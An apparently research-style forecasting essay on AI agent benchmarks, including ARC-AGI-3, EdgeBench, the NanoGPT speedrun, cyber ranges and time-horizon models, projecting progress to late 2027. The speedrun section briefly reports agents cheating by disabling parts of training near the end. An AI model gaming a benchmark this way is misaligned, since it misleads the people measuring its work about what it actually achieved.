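That score projects to 89% by the end of 2027 at the common rate and 76% at half that rate. The best earlier Claude model fully completed 53%, which suggests slow progress, but because of rounding the true gain could be anywhere from one to three points. Agents that fail near the end of a task are probably easier to improve than agents that fail at the start, because training can reward the few missing steps. Desktop work is likely to pass the bar, but by a smaller margin than terminal work.

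Agents are further along in web research when the answer is a single fact. They had passed the bar on BrowseComp by June 2026, so they have solved that kind of task unless leaked answers inflated the results. On WANDR, another web-research benchmark, Opus 5.5 scored 72.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 82.1%. Both scores use a relaxed scoring rule, so they don't show that an agent can fully complete 80% of the tasks.

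AutomationBench simulates office tasks that run across several applications. A program could check such a task by comparing the final records with the correct ones. Fable 5 scored 17.1% in June. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. Carbon became generally available on 10 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so it counts as a public model. The best of these scores rose by about 0.35 a month in log-odds from June to November, and at that rate it would pass 80% in spring 2027.

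That rate probably won't last. thezvi attributes Fable 5.2's gain over the previous best Claude model mostly to higher spending. A forecast with no cap on cost can include that gain, but a company can't keep multiplying what it spends on each task. At the common rate, the score would pass 80% in about August 2027.

### Simulated network attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. No agent completed it until April 2026, when one succeeded in three of ten runs. In a later test, six of ten runs succeeded. The increase of 1.25 in log-odds has a standard error of 0.94, so it could be due to chance. The later result is consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. Ten runs on one network are also weak evidence of how an agent would do on others.

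Scores are higher on other security benchmarks. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% and Opus 5.5 scores 67.6%. Anthropic's table also gives 61.0% for OpenAI, but Franzen notes that the companies used different tasks, so only the two Claude scores are closely comparable. OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench. In Anthropic's test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, up from 78.3% for its predecessor. thezvi adds that the newer model's lead shrinks when the test limits how many reports a model may file, so some of the gain may come from making more guesses.

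Limited access is the main obstacle to counting these tasks as solved, because the public-release rule excludes Mythos. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and that the models' safeguards restrict some legitimate security testing. Companies may relax such limits as they get better at telling defenders from attackers. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1.

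Restricted models will very probably complete 80% of simulated attacks like those in CyScenarioBench by the end of 2027, since Mythos would reach 89% even at half the common rate. Whether a public model will too depends mostly on what companies decide to allow. These forecasts don't cover attacks on real networks, where defenders may notice and respond.

### Open mathematics problems

Agents now solve nearly all hard math problems with known answers, but few unsolved ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI also has a FrontierMath Erdős set, drawn from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. In September 2026, AI solved two of its 68 problems under a fixed budget.

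Two out of 68 is 2.9%, but the true success rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 10%. At the common rate, 2.9% would become about 21% by the end of 2027, with a plausible range of 3% to 50%. For the success rate to reach 80%, its log-odds would have to rise by about 0.32 a month for more than 15 months. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose that fast for eight months, but people had already written a solution to every task in that benchmark.

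A larger budget would raise the starting point, especially if the agent can test thousands of candidate proofs with a checker and submit only one that passes. It is unclear how much this would help. Nobody knows how many of the 68 problems a perfect agent could solve in 2027, and agents will probably solve the easiest ones first. Agents are likely to solve more Erdős problems next year, but unlikely to solve 80% of the set.

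Agents are getting much better at translating known proofs into languages like Lean, which let a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that Fable 5.2 did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in the 1990s, so Fable 5.2 didn't have to discover one. NewsBricks reports that a team of 1,000 agents did the work with minimal human help, and that an earlier attempt with an unreleased Claude model took 11 days.

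So far, Anthropic is the only source for the claim. Lean would reject a faulty step, but outside mathematicians would need to run the checker themselves, confirm that the formal statement is Fermat's theorem, and check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. That is far less work than refereeing the whole proof by hand. Even if the result is confirmed, it is a single theorem. Anthropic's system card also reports what appears to be a more limited version of the same test, in which the largest team of Fable agents got only 35% of the way, up from 21% for the best earlier model.

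### A checkable task that moved slowly

If an automatic check were enough for fast progress, agents should also do well at the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on the same hardware. The result is a time in seconds, and a training run takes less than two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024.

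In July 2026, METR (2026) published a comparison of agents and people on this task. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that a person needs about 16 hours to achieve a 1% speedup, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then started six agent runs from record number 78, set in March, and spent about $10,000 on each. For each run, METR looked for the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

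The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would speed it up by about 4% at METR's estimated price. That price is very uncertain, but METR expects errors in it to have little effect on the models' ranking.

One problem is that the check is noisy, because training times vary from run to run. An agent that tries many small changes and keeps the fastest result will often keep a lucky one. When METR timed the final programs again, the apparent gains of the two older models disappeared. Averaging many timings solves this but costs money, and experiments already made up 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's runs. METR thinks its setup wasted some of that money, but doubts that a cheaper setup would have produced much larger speedups.

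The agents also ran short of ideas. METR compares them to apple pickers who can reach only the low branches. They pick the easy fruit faster than a person would, but leave little for a second agent sent to the same tree. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' changes usable and praised one from GPT-5.5, but considered most of the rest adjustments to existing settings. The Decoder reports that the agents sometimes cheated, for example by turning off parts of the training just before the end.

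Unlike most coding benchmarks, the speedrun and the Erdős problems require going beyond what anyone has done before. An automatic check can confirm that an idea works, but the agent has to come up with the idea first. If the agent has a 5% chance of doing so on each try, a hundred tries will probably be enough. If the chance is one in a million, a hundred tries won't be enough, and training will have almost no successes to reward. Before projecting a fast rise, a forecaster should ask whether agents already succeed occasionally and whether people already know how to do the task.

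With newer models, the speedrun looks less like an exception. METR tested nothing more recent than Opus 4.8. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest. That contest is limited to improving the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the model. Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of the gap between the starting point and a reference result, Opus 5 closed 53.6% and Fable 5 closed 81.7%. Fable's run lasted more than eight days, and its score after the first 24 hours works out at about 41%, so it kept finding improvements long after the first day.

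Prime Intellect withheld earlier contributions from the agents because agents in its previous experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps from paying too much attention to existing ones. Fable may therefore have rediscovered, or remembered from training, methods that people had already found. None of the listed models reached the reference result. On this evidence, agents will probably match it by the end of 2027, but there is much less reason to expect them to keep setting new records without human help.

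This will also get harder to test. METR wants to start agents from a record that is too recent to have been in their training data, but that other agents haven't already improved, because those agents would have taken the easy gains. In an April post, METR (2026) noted that the leaderboard already credited AI agents with four recent contributions.

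## Exploring and adapting in unfamiliar environments

Nearly all the tasks discussed so far begin with a description of the job. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent may be given neither the goal nor the rules. It then has to explore by acting to find out how things work, and adapt by changing its behaviour based on what it finds and keeping the change. For example, someone with a new coffee machine explores by pressing buttons to see what they do, and adapts by using the right one from then on.

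Until mid-2026 there were good reasons to expect exploring and adapting to stay hard for AI agents. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that reasoning models can automate work when they know enough about the subject and have an exact way to check their answers. In an unfamiliar environment, they know little and often have no such check. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, concluded that even systems that did well on static puzzles couldn't learn by themselves. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) adds that training data usually leaves out the trial and error by which experts reach their results.

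Adapting is also hard for agents because using a model doesn't change its parameters, the numbers set during training. Anything an agent learns during a task exists only in the text and files that the harness keeps for it. If the harness drops them, the agent has to relearn whatever was in them.

### How the ARC-AGI-3 games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games, 25 of them public and the rest private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so outside knowledge is little help. In a maze game called tu93, for example, the player has to work out how guards and moving patrols behave.

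Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so an agent can think for any length of time. To prevent wins by luck, the designers aimed for random play to solve a level less than once in 10,000 tries, except on some opening levels.

ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March, claiming that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The human figure means that people can finish every game, not that a typical player does. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and considered it for the benchmark only if at least two finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

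Scores depend on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person. If the agent finishes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, its score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. The game's score is an average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Levels the agent doesn't finish score zero.

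Suppose an agent finishes the first three levels of a five-level game, using twice as many actions as the baseline on each. It scores 25% on each of those levels and (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 15, or 10%, on the game. If it had matched the baseline, it would have scored 40% on the game. An agent can therefore finish most of a game's levels and still get a low score.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in just over five months

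ARC Prize tests every company's models in the same plain harness, now called the Standard harness. The table lists successive record scores in that harness on the 55 private games ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The last column gives values from a straight line, on a log-odds scale, through the March and July scores.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Score on the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
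| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 11% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27% |

For two months, ARC-AGI-3 looked as hard as its designers intended. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*), and Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of only 1.5% (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize reports the two largest jumps, which followed within three months, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

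The line through the March and July scores rises by about 0.81 a month in log-odds and reaches 50% around the second week of October. Using the 0.26% from the launch announcement as the starting score would move that date to late September. Astra had passed 50% by 3 September, so the line's date was about a month late. The line was much less accurate at predicting the score, giving 27% for 3 September, when the best model scored 62.7%.

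A more cautious forecast would have been much further off. At 0.14 a month, the common rate for coding benchmarks, a score of 7.8% in July 2026 would reach 50% at the end of 2027.

Part of the speed comes from the squaring in the scoring formula. If an agent that finishes every level goes from using ten times as many actions as people to twice as many, its score rises from 1% to 25%, a gain of 3.5 in log-odds. Without the squaring, it would rise from 10% to 50%, a gain of 2.2. ARC Prize also found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A game's score can then jump from near zero to near the maximum, while a success rate averaged over many small tasks would rise gradually.

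The tests also changed slightly. Around 1 June, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to encourage models to write down information they might need later. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, the interface accounts for some of the rise from 7.8% to 30.2%.

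### Memory and the harness gap

OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the model was losing most of what it had worked out. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters.

After OpenAI changed two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games almost tripled, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text as before. One setting kept its private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, replaced an overlong history with a summary. The 38.3% can't be fairly compared with the official 7.8%, though people often do so, because the official score comes from the private games, which are harder.

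In September ARC Prize added its own version of this setup, the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer built. For Astra, the difference was enormous:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

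Oddly, in the Standard column, Astra does better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. Astra could work out nearly all the rules, but in the Standard harness it often failed to write down enough to use them later.

The adapter has no strategies for these games, which makes its results more convincing than those of a custom-built harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a custom harness from Duke University whose builders had seen only three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. General-purpose harnesses seem to work better across different games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 in the company's ordinary harness, although no independent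 group appears to have confirmed it.

Another company's experiment separates finding a game's rules from using them. In Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals for them. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, scored 96.4% after reading the manuals. Evidently, one agent can pass on what it has learned to another in writing, at least when the rules stay the same.

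Keeping more text isn't always enough, because an agent can remember a wrong guess. In *Continual Harness*, Karten tries to prevent this by attaching a confidence rating to every remembered rule, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for one the agent has confirmed repeatedly.

These games are solved, because the rule for "solved" allows any harness and the 99.9% score is high enough to show that Astra finished all 55 games, since missing just the last level of a five-level game would lower that game's score by a third. But the Standard score is more informative about work that lasts weeks, because no harness can keep everything and the agent has to choose what to save.

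By November, several companies had models scoring at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, results can come from either harness, so these scores shouldn't be added to the series that ends at 62.7%.

Many smaller models still score near the bottom on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version with static puzzles, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.8%. Some of that gap may be due to the harness, but it supports the original claim that exploring requires more than the ability to solve static puzzles. Astra's 99.9% run was also expensive, at about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 a game plus $5 for each game they finished.

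### Whether the gain is narrow

A company could raise its ARC-AGI-3 score by training on thousands of similar games. Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement. ARC Prize suspects that similar training raised scores on earlier versions of its benchmark. When it tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number codes for colours, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned them.

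The best evidence for a narrow gain comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on that genre of puzzle, though it's impossible to tell from Witness results what Anthropic trained on.

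Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize interprets the same results differently, arguing that one bad game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning that helps it explore and plan. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

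Ning and Kamradt both accept that there was some general improvement, so they disagree less than it first appears. Witness casts doubt on the size of the jump on ARC-AGI-3. The private ARC-AGI-3 games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so memorizing the public games wouldn't be enough, but practicing on similar games could still help.

Ning's results predate Astra, which was a bigger improvement. In a statement OpenAI published at the launch, Kamradt called Astra a meaningful step change in learning new environments. ARC Prize's logs support his claim to some extent. They show Astra inventing a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, then using it to plan several moves ahead. That is a general technique, but a model could also have learned it by practicing on puzzle games. A Witness score for Astra would be better evidence than either argument.

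For now, a forecaster should treat short, rule-based puzzle games as solved, but give the jump in performance on them less weight when forecasting tasks that are less similar. Ning expects agents to handle a wider range of tasks as companies train them on more unusual cases, as happened in coding.

### Learning over hours and days

EdgeBench, which ByteDance published in July 2026, tests whether agents keep improving over a much longer period than the few minutes a person needs for an ARC-AGI-3 game. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software engineering, formal proofs and games. Agents get at least 12 hours on each task. Experts needed an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which ByteDance recorded their effort. An agent can run its own tests at any time. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden criteria and returns feedback.

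In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to recreate the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the raw data. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The judge's feedback showed that the agent's model of the colliding objects was the weakest part, so the agent concentrated on improving that model, then kept the improved version and fixed the remaining errors. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100.

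Scores on single tasks jump and stall like this, but the average over all 134 follows a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average of the best scores after t hours, S_max is the ceiling, and t_mid is the time at which the average reaches half the ceiling. A larger β means that the improvement happens over a shorter period. The curve is called log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale.

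They explain the shape by treating a task as a network of parts that help to unlock one another. If x is the share already unlocked, progress depends on both x, which supplies useful discoveries, and 1 − x, which is what remains to be found:

dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

The logarithm comes from the assumption that each additional step in difficulty multiplies the amount an agent has to search. Solving the equation gives the curve above.

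In a modest test, ByteDance fitted the curve to the first six and a half hours of each model's 12-hour runs, and it predicted the average for the remaining hours with a typical error below one point. The same shape also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks.

The curve implies that extra time soon stops helping much in longer runs. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. A curve fitted to those three scores levels off at about 54 and gives 51.3 at 12 hours, which matches the actual score. It predicts about 53 after 24 hours and 54 after 72, so running the agent for 72 hours instead of 12 would add fewer than three points. By comparison, GPT-5.5 scored nine points more than GPT-5.4 when both ran for 12 hours.

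That ceiling is less certain than the close fit suggests. Three other S-shaped curves fitted ByteDance's data almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points versus 0.39, and they approach their ceilings at different speeds. The researchers also warn that their curve may fail when a task has a severe bottleneck, and that the fitted ceiling isn't an absolute limit. An agent that finds a new approach on the third day could exceed it. The benchmark excludes tasks whose main difficulty is visual, such as operating a desktop.

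A best-so-far score can rise through luck alone. To measure how much comes from learning, ByteDance gave Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs that each started from scratch. On 17 tasks, the continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of the six averaged 36.1, so experience added about seven points. Expanding Opus 4.8's context window from 200,000 to a million tokens also added 4.4 points after 12 hours, even though it could save notes and files in both cases.

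Adding more agents has helped less. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compared a single agent with small organisations of agents on 49 of the public EdgeBench tasks, excluding tasks that were faulty or that agents could cheat on. After 12 hours, the average score was 0.185 for the single agent and 0.198 for an organisation in which a lead agent could hire four others.

Better models learn faster, however. ByteDance picked 18 tasks on which models from September 2025 onwards started with similar scores, then measured how much each model improved in two hours. The leading models' gain doubled about every three months. Another 20 months at that pace would multiply the gain by roughly 100, which is impossible on a 100-point scale unless the gain is now about one point or less. The trend is good evidence that agents are getting better at learning from feedback, but forecasters can't extrapolate it to the end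 of 2027.

### Long games and learning from one task to the next

Commercial games give agents more to explore than ARC-AGI-3 does. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone, beaten the card game Slay the Spire and completed the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You. A model may have read guides to all of these well-known games. In March, TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) described exploration as a major bottleneck in Pokémon, despite the amount of text about the game.

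GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which is a better test because the game came out after the model's training data ended and the challenge is randomized. But the sequel shares many ideas with the original game, and one win is weak evidence of how often the model would win.

Private games avoid the problem of published guides. James's *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* describes a text adventure of ten connected rooms in which the player has to find a handle, fit it to a crank and turn a rotating room until its openings line up with the doors. Agents still did badly on it when he wrote that post. James later reported the first complete solution in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*. His harness made the agent choose actions that would test its hypotheses and then confirm, revise or discard them. He had changed the harness the night before,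 so the success isn't all due to the model.

The eight games in EdgeBench are harder, and skilled people usually spend tens of hours mastering them. After 12 hours, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.3 out of 100 on these games and GPT-5.5 averaged 39.1. Opus 4.8 did much better on software engineering, averaging 67.4. Both models predate the big jumps on ARC-AGI-3, so current agents would probably score higher on the games.

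There is much less evidence on whether agents learn from one task to the next, as an employee does over months in a job. EdgeBench and ARC-AGI-3 both measure improvement within a single task or game. Continual Learning Bench, which ByteDance's review of other benchmarks includes, uses sequences of tasks, but it has only six, and the agent's actions mostly don't affect what information it gets. Agno's manuals show that lessons can pass between agents playing the same game, but not that playing nine new games makes an agent better at the tenth.

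### What agents are likely to solve by December 2027

Short games with fixed rules are already solved by the criterion used here, and less familiar games will probably follow. If Witness scores can be read as percentages, Opus 5's score would rise from 43.4 to about 89 by the end of 2027 if its log-odds grew at the common rate of 0.14 a month, and to 72 at half that rate. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 improved much faster, but some of that improvement may not carry over. It seems reasonable to give agents a 75% chance of solving a private set of short games with unfamiliar combinations of rules.

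Results on the next ARC benchmark are harder to predict. AI systems stayed below 20% on the first version for about five years. Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the second 16 months after its release in March 2025, and a model that could use its own memory features beat the third in little more than five months. TBPN Digest reports that ARC Prize has begun work on a fourth version and hopes to release a new one each year, but hasn't committed to a date. ARC Prize says it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself, both of which are further from what agents have solved. If the fourth version comes out by mid-2027 and again consists of games with a definite way to win, agents are more likely than not to pass 80% by December, but they probably won't if it tests open-ended innovation.

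On day-long tasks like EdgeBench's, the average score will probably pass 80. Opus 4.8's score of 51.3 would rise to about 94 at the common rate and 80 at half that rate. But many of these tasks have no finishing point, so an average of 80 wouldn't mean that agents complete 80% of them. The forecast for long games is less certain, since the same two rates would raise the score of 39.3 to 90 and 71. Agents have perhaps a 60% chance of averaging 80 on the EdgeBench games.

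Agents are unlikely to solve learning across many different tasks over weeks or months within the next year. The harness can save their notes, but they still have to recognise which lessons will matter in a job they haven't seen yet. Astra's results in the Standard harness show how much worse a strong model can do when it chooses its own notes. Better memory could bring a sudden improvement, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, but no large benchmark for this kind of learning yet has a score from which to project that improvement.

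## Long tasks and recovery from errors

An agent that remembers everything it has learned can still fail a long task, because each step is another chance to make a mistake that ruins the result. Its success rate falls faster with task length if it makes mistakes more often or corrects fewer of them.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability e, and a single unrepaired mistake is enough to fail the task. If the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability

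(1 − e(1 − r))^n

For an agent that gets 99% of steps right, this gives:

| Steps in the task | No mistakes repaired | 80% repaired | 95% repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% | 78% |

To succeed on 80% of 500-step tasks, this agent would have to repair about 95.5% of its mistakes. Alternatively, it could keep repairing 80% of them but get 99.78% of steps right instead of 99%.

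Because errors compound over many steps, results on short tasks can hide progress on long ones. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step would hardly show on a benchmark of single steps, but it doubles the length of task that an agent completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138, if the agent doesn't correct its errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument against the view that larger models are bringing ever smaller gains.

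The formula simplifies real tasks, in which some steps are much harder than others, many mistakes do no harm, and repairing a mistake takes extra steps that can also go wrong.

The formula also treats every mistake as repairable, which is often false outside a test. A coding agent can restore a file from an earlier version, but it can't unsend an email or recover a database that nobody backed up. If one mistake in ten is irreversible, an agent that repairs all the others still completes only 61% of 500-step tasks, so better repair alone can't get it to 80%. It also has to avoid irreversible mistakes, for example by trying a risky command on a copy first or asking a person to confirm it. Benchmarks that run in a disposable copy of a computer system may contain few such mistakes, in which case their scores would overstate how well agents recover in real work.

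### How agents react to their own mistakes

The formula also assumes that a mistake doesn't affect later steps once it is repaired. To test whether earlier mistakes affect later steps, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the knowledge and the plan that a long task required, so the models only had to carry out the plan. The models still failed when simple tasks were made longer, and they were more likely to make a mistake when the record of the task already contained their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and they found that making the models larger didn't reduce it.

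A modest effect of this kind greatly reduces success on tasks with hundreds of steps. Suppose the agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 80% of its mistakes has an error rate that rises from 1% to 2% after its first mistake, even if it repairs that mistake. Its success rate falls from 82% to 77% on 100-step tasks and from 37% to 18% on 500-step tasks.

Sinha and colleagues found that self-conditioning was weaker in models that reason before they answer, and that these models could carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. The leading agents now all use such models, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2025. A harness might reduce it further by summarising the work after each repair and omitting the mistake.

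Some direct evidence also suggests that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by a later model. GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed, while the later model was much more likely to change its approach. Agents still had trouble when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to search for information, as one would expect if they can fix only the mistakes they notice.

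### Ord's half-life model

Step counts are hard to compare between tasks, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. His model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the task would take a person. Success then decays like a radioactive element. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

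2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's success rate, because the agent has to get through both halves. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would therefore complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

The model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing one stretch of work has a 51% chance of completing three in a row. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

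Horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote, so he expected from these ratios that agents would reach any given task length at 80% success about one year after they reached it at 50%, and at 99% about four years after. If horizons double every four months, the same model gives delays of about six and a half months and two years.

Ord compared his curve with METR's by eye and judged that they fitted about equally well. The horizons METR has since published are a better test:

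| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | METR's 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by METR's 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 63 minutes | 13.8 |
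| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5.2 hours | about 4 hours | at least 4 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the 80% horizon for Mythos comes from Naam. The Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, from February 2026, before it corrected its statistical model. The table mixes METR's old and new task suites, so it is better for comparing one model's two horizons than for comparing different models.

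All five AI models have a shorter 80% horizon than Ord's model predicts, though the size of the gap is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon starts at 109 minutes. At that value, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far above the measured 27. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 estimate: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

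Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is roughly flat for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. This adds to the noise because a small change in an agent's success rate in that range can move its 80% horizon by many minutes. The measured 80% horizons of the first three models in the table all fall in that range. The widening gap from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence of a trend, especially since the gap for Mythos may be back near four.

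### Why the 80% horizon is too short for the model

A gap wider than Ord predicted means that success falls more gradually with length than his curve does. Agents fail more often than the model says on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and less often on longer ones. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows for this:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the overall time scale and κ sets the shape of the curve. When κ = 1, the formula is the same as Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the success rate falls steeply over short tasks and then more slowly as tasks get longer. Hamilton found κ values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR timed. At κ = 0.6, the 50% horizon would be 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon, which is closer to most of METR's measurements than the ratio at κ = 1.

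Hamilton took these values to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it survives, and that the effect is stronger in people because they are better at correcting errors. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the argument and gave up his assumption of a constant hazard rate. He was puzzled that Hamilton's fit gave Opus 4.5 about the same κ as other agents, because he had expected a more human-like value, which would have explained the model's wide gap. He suggested that there may be too little data on any single model.

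Inferring the agent's behaviour from the curve is a mistake, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's chance of failing in any given minute stays constant throughout each task. Averaging the success rates for both kinds gives a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. The average success rate falls more slowly on long tasks only because the agent fails nearly all the hard ones at those lengths. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

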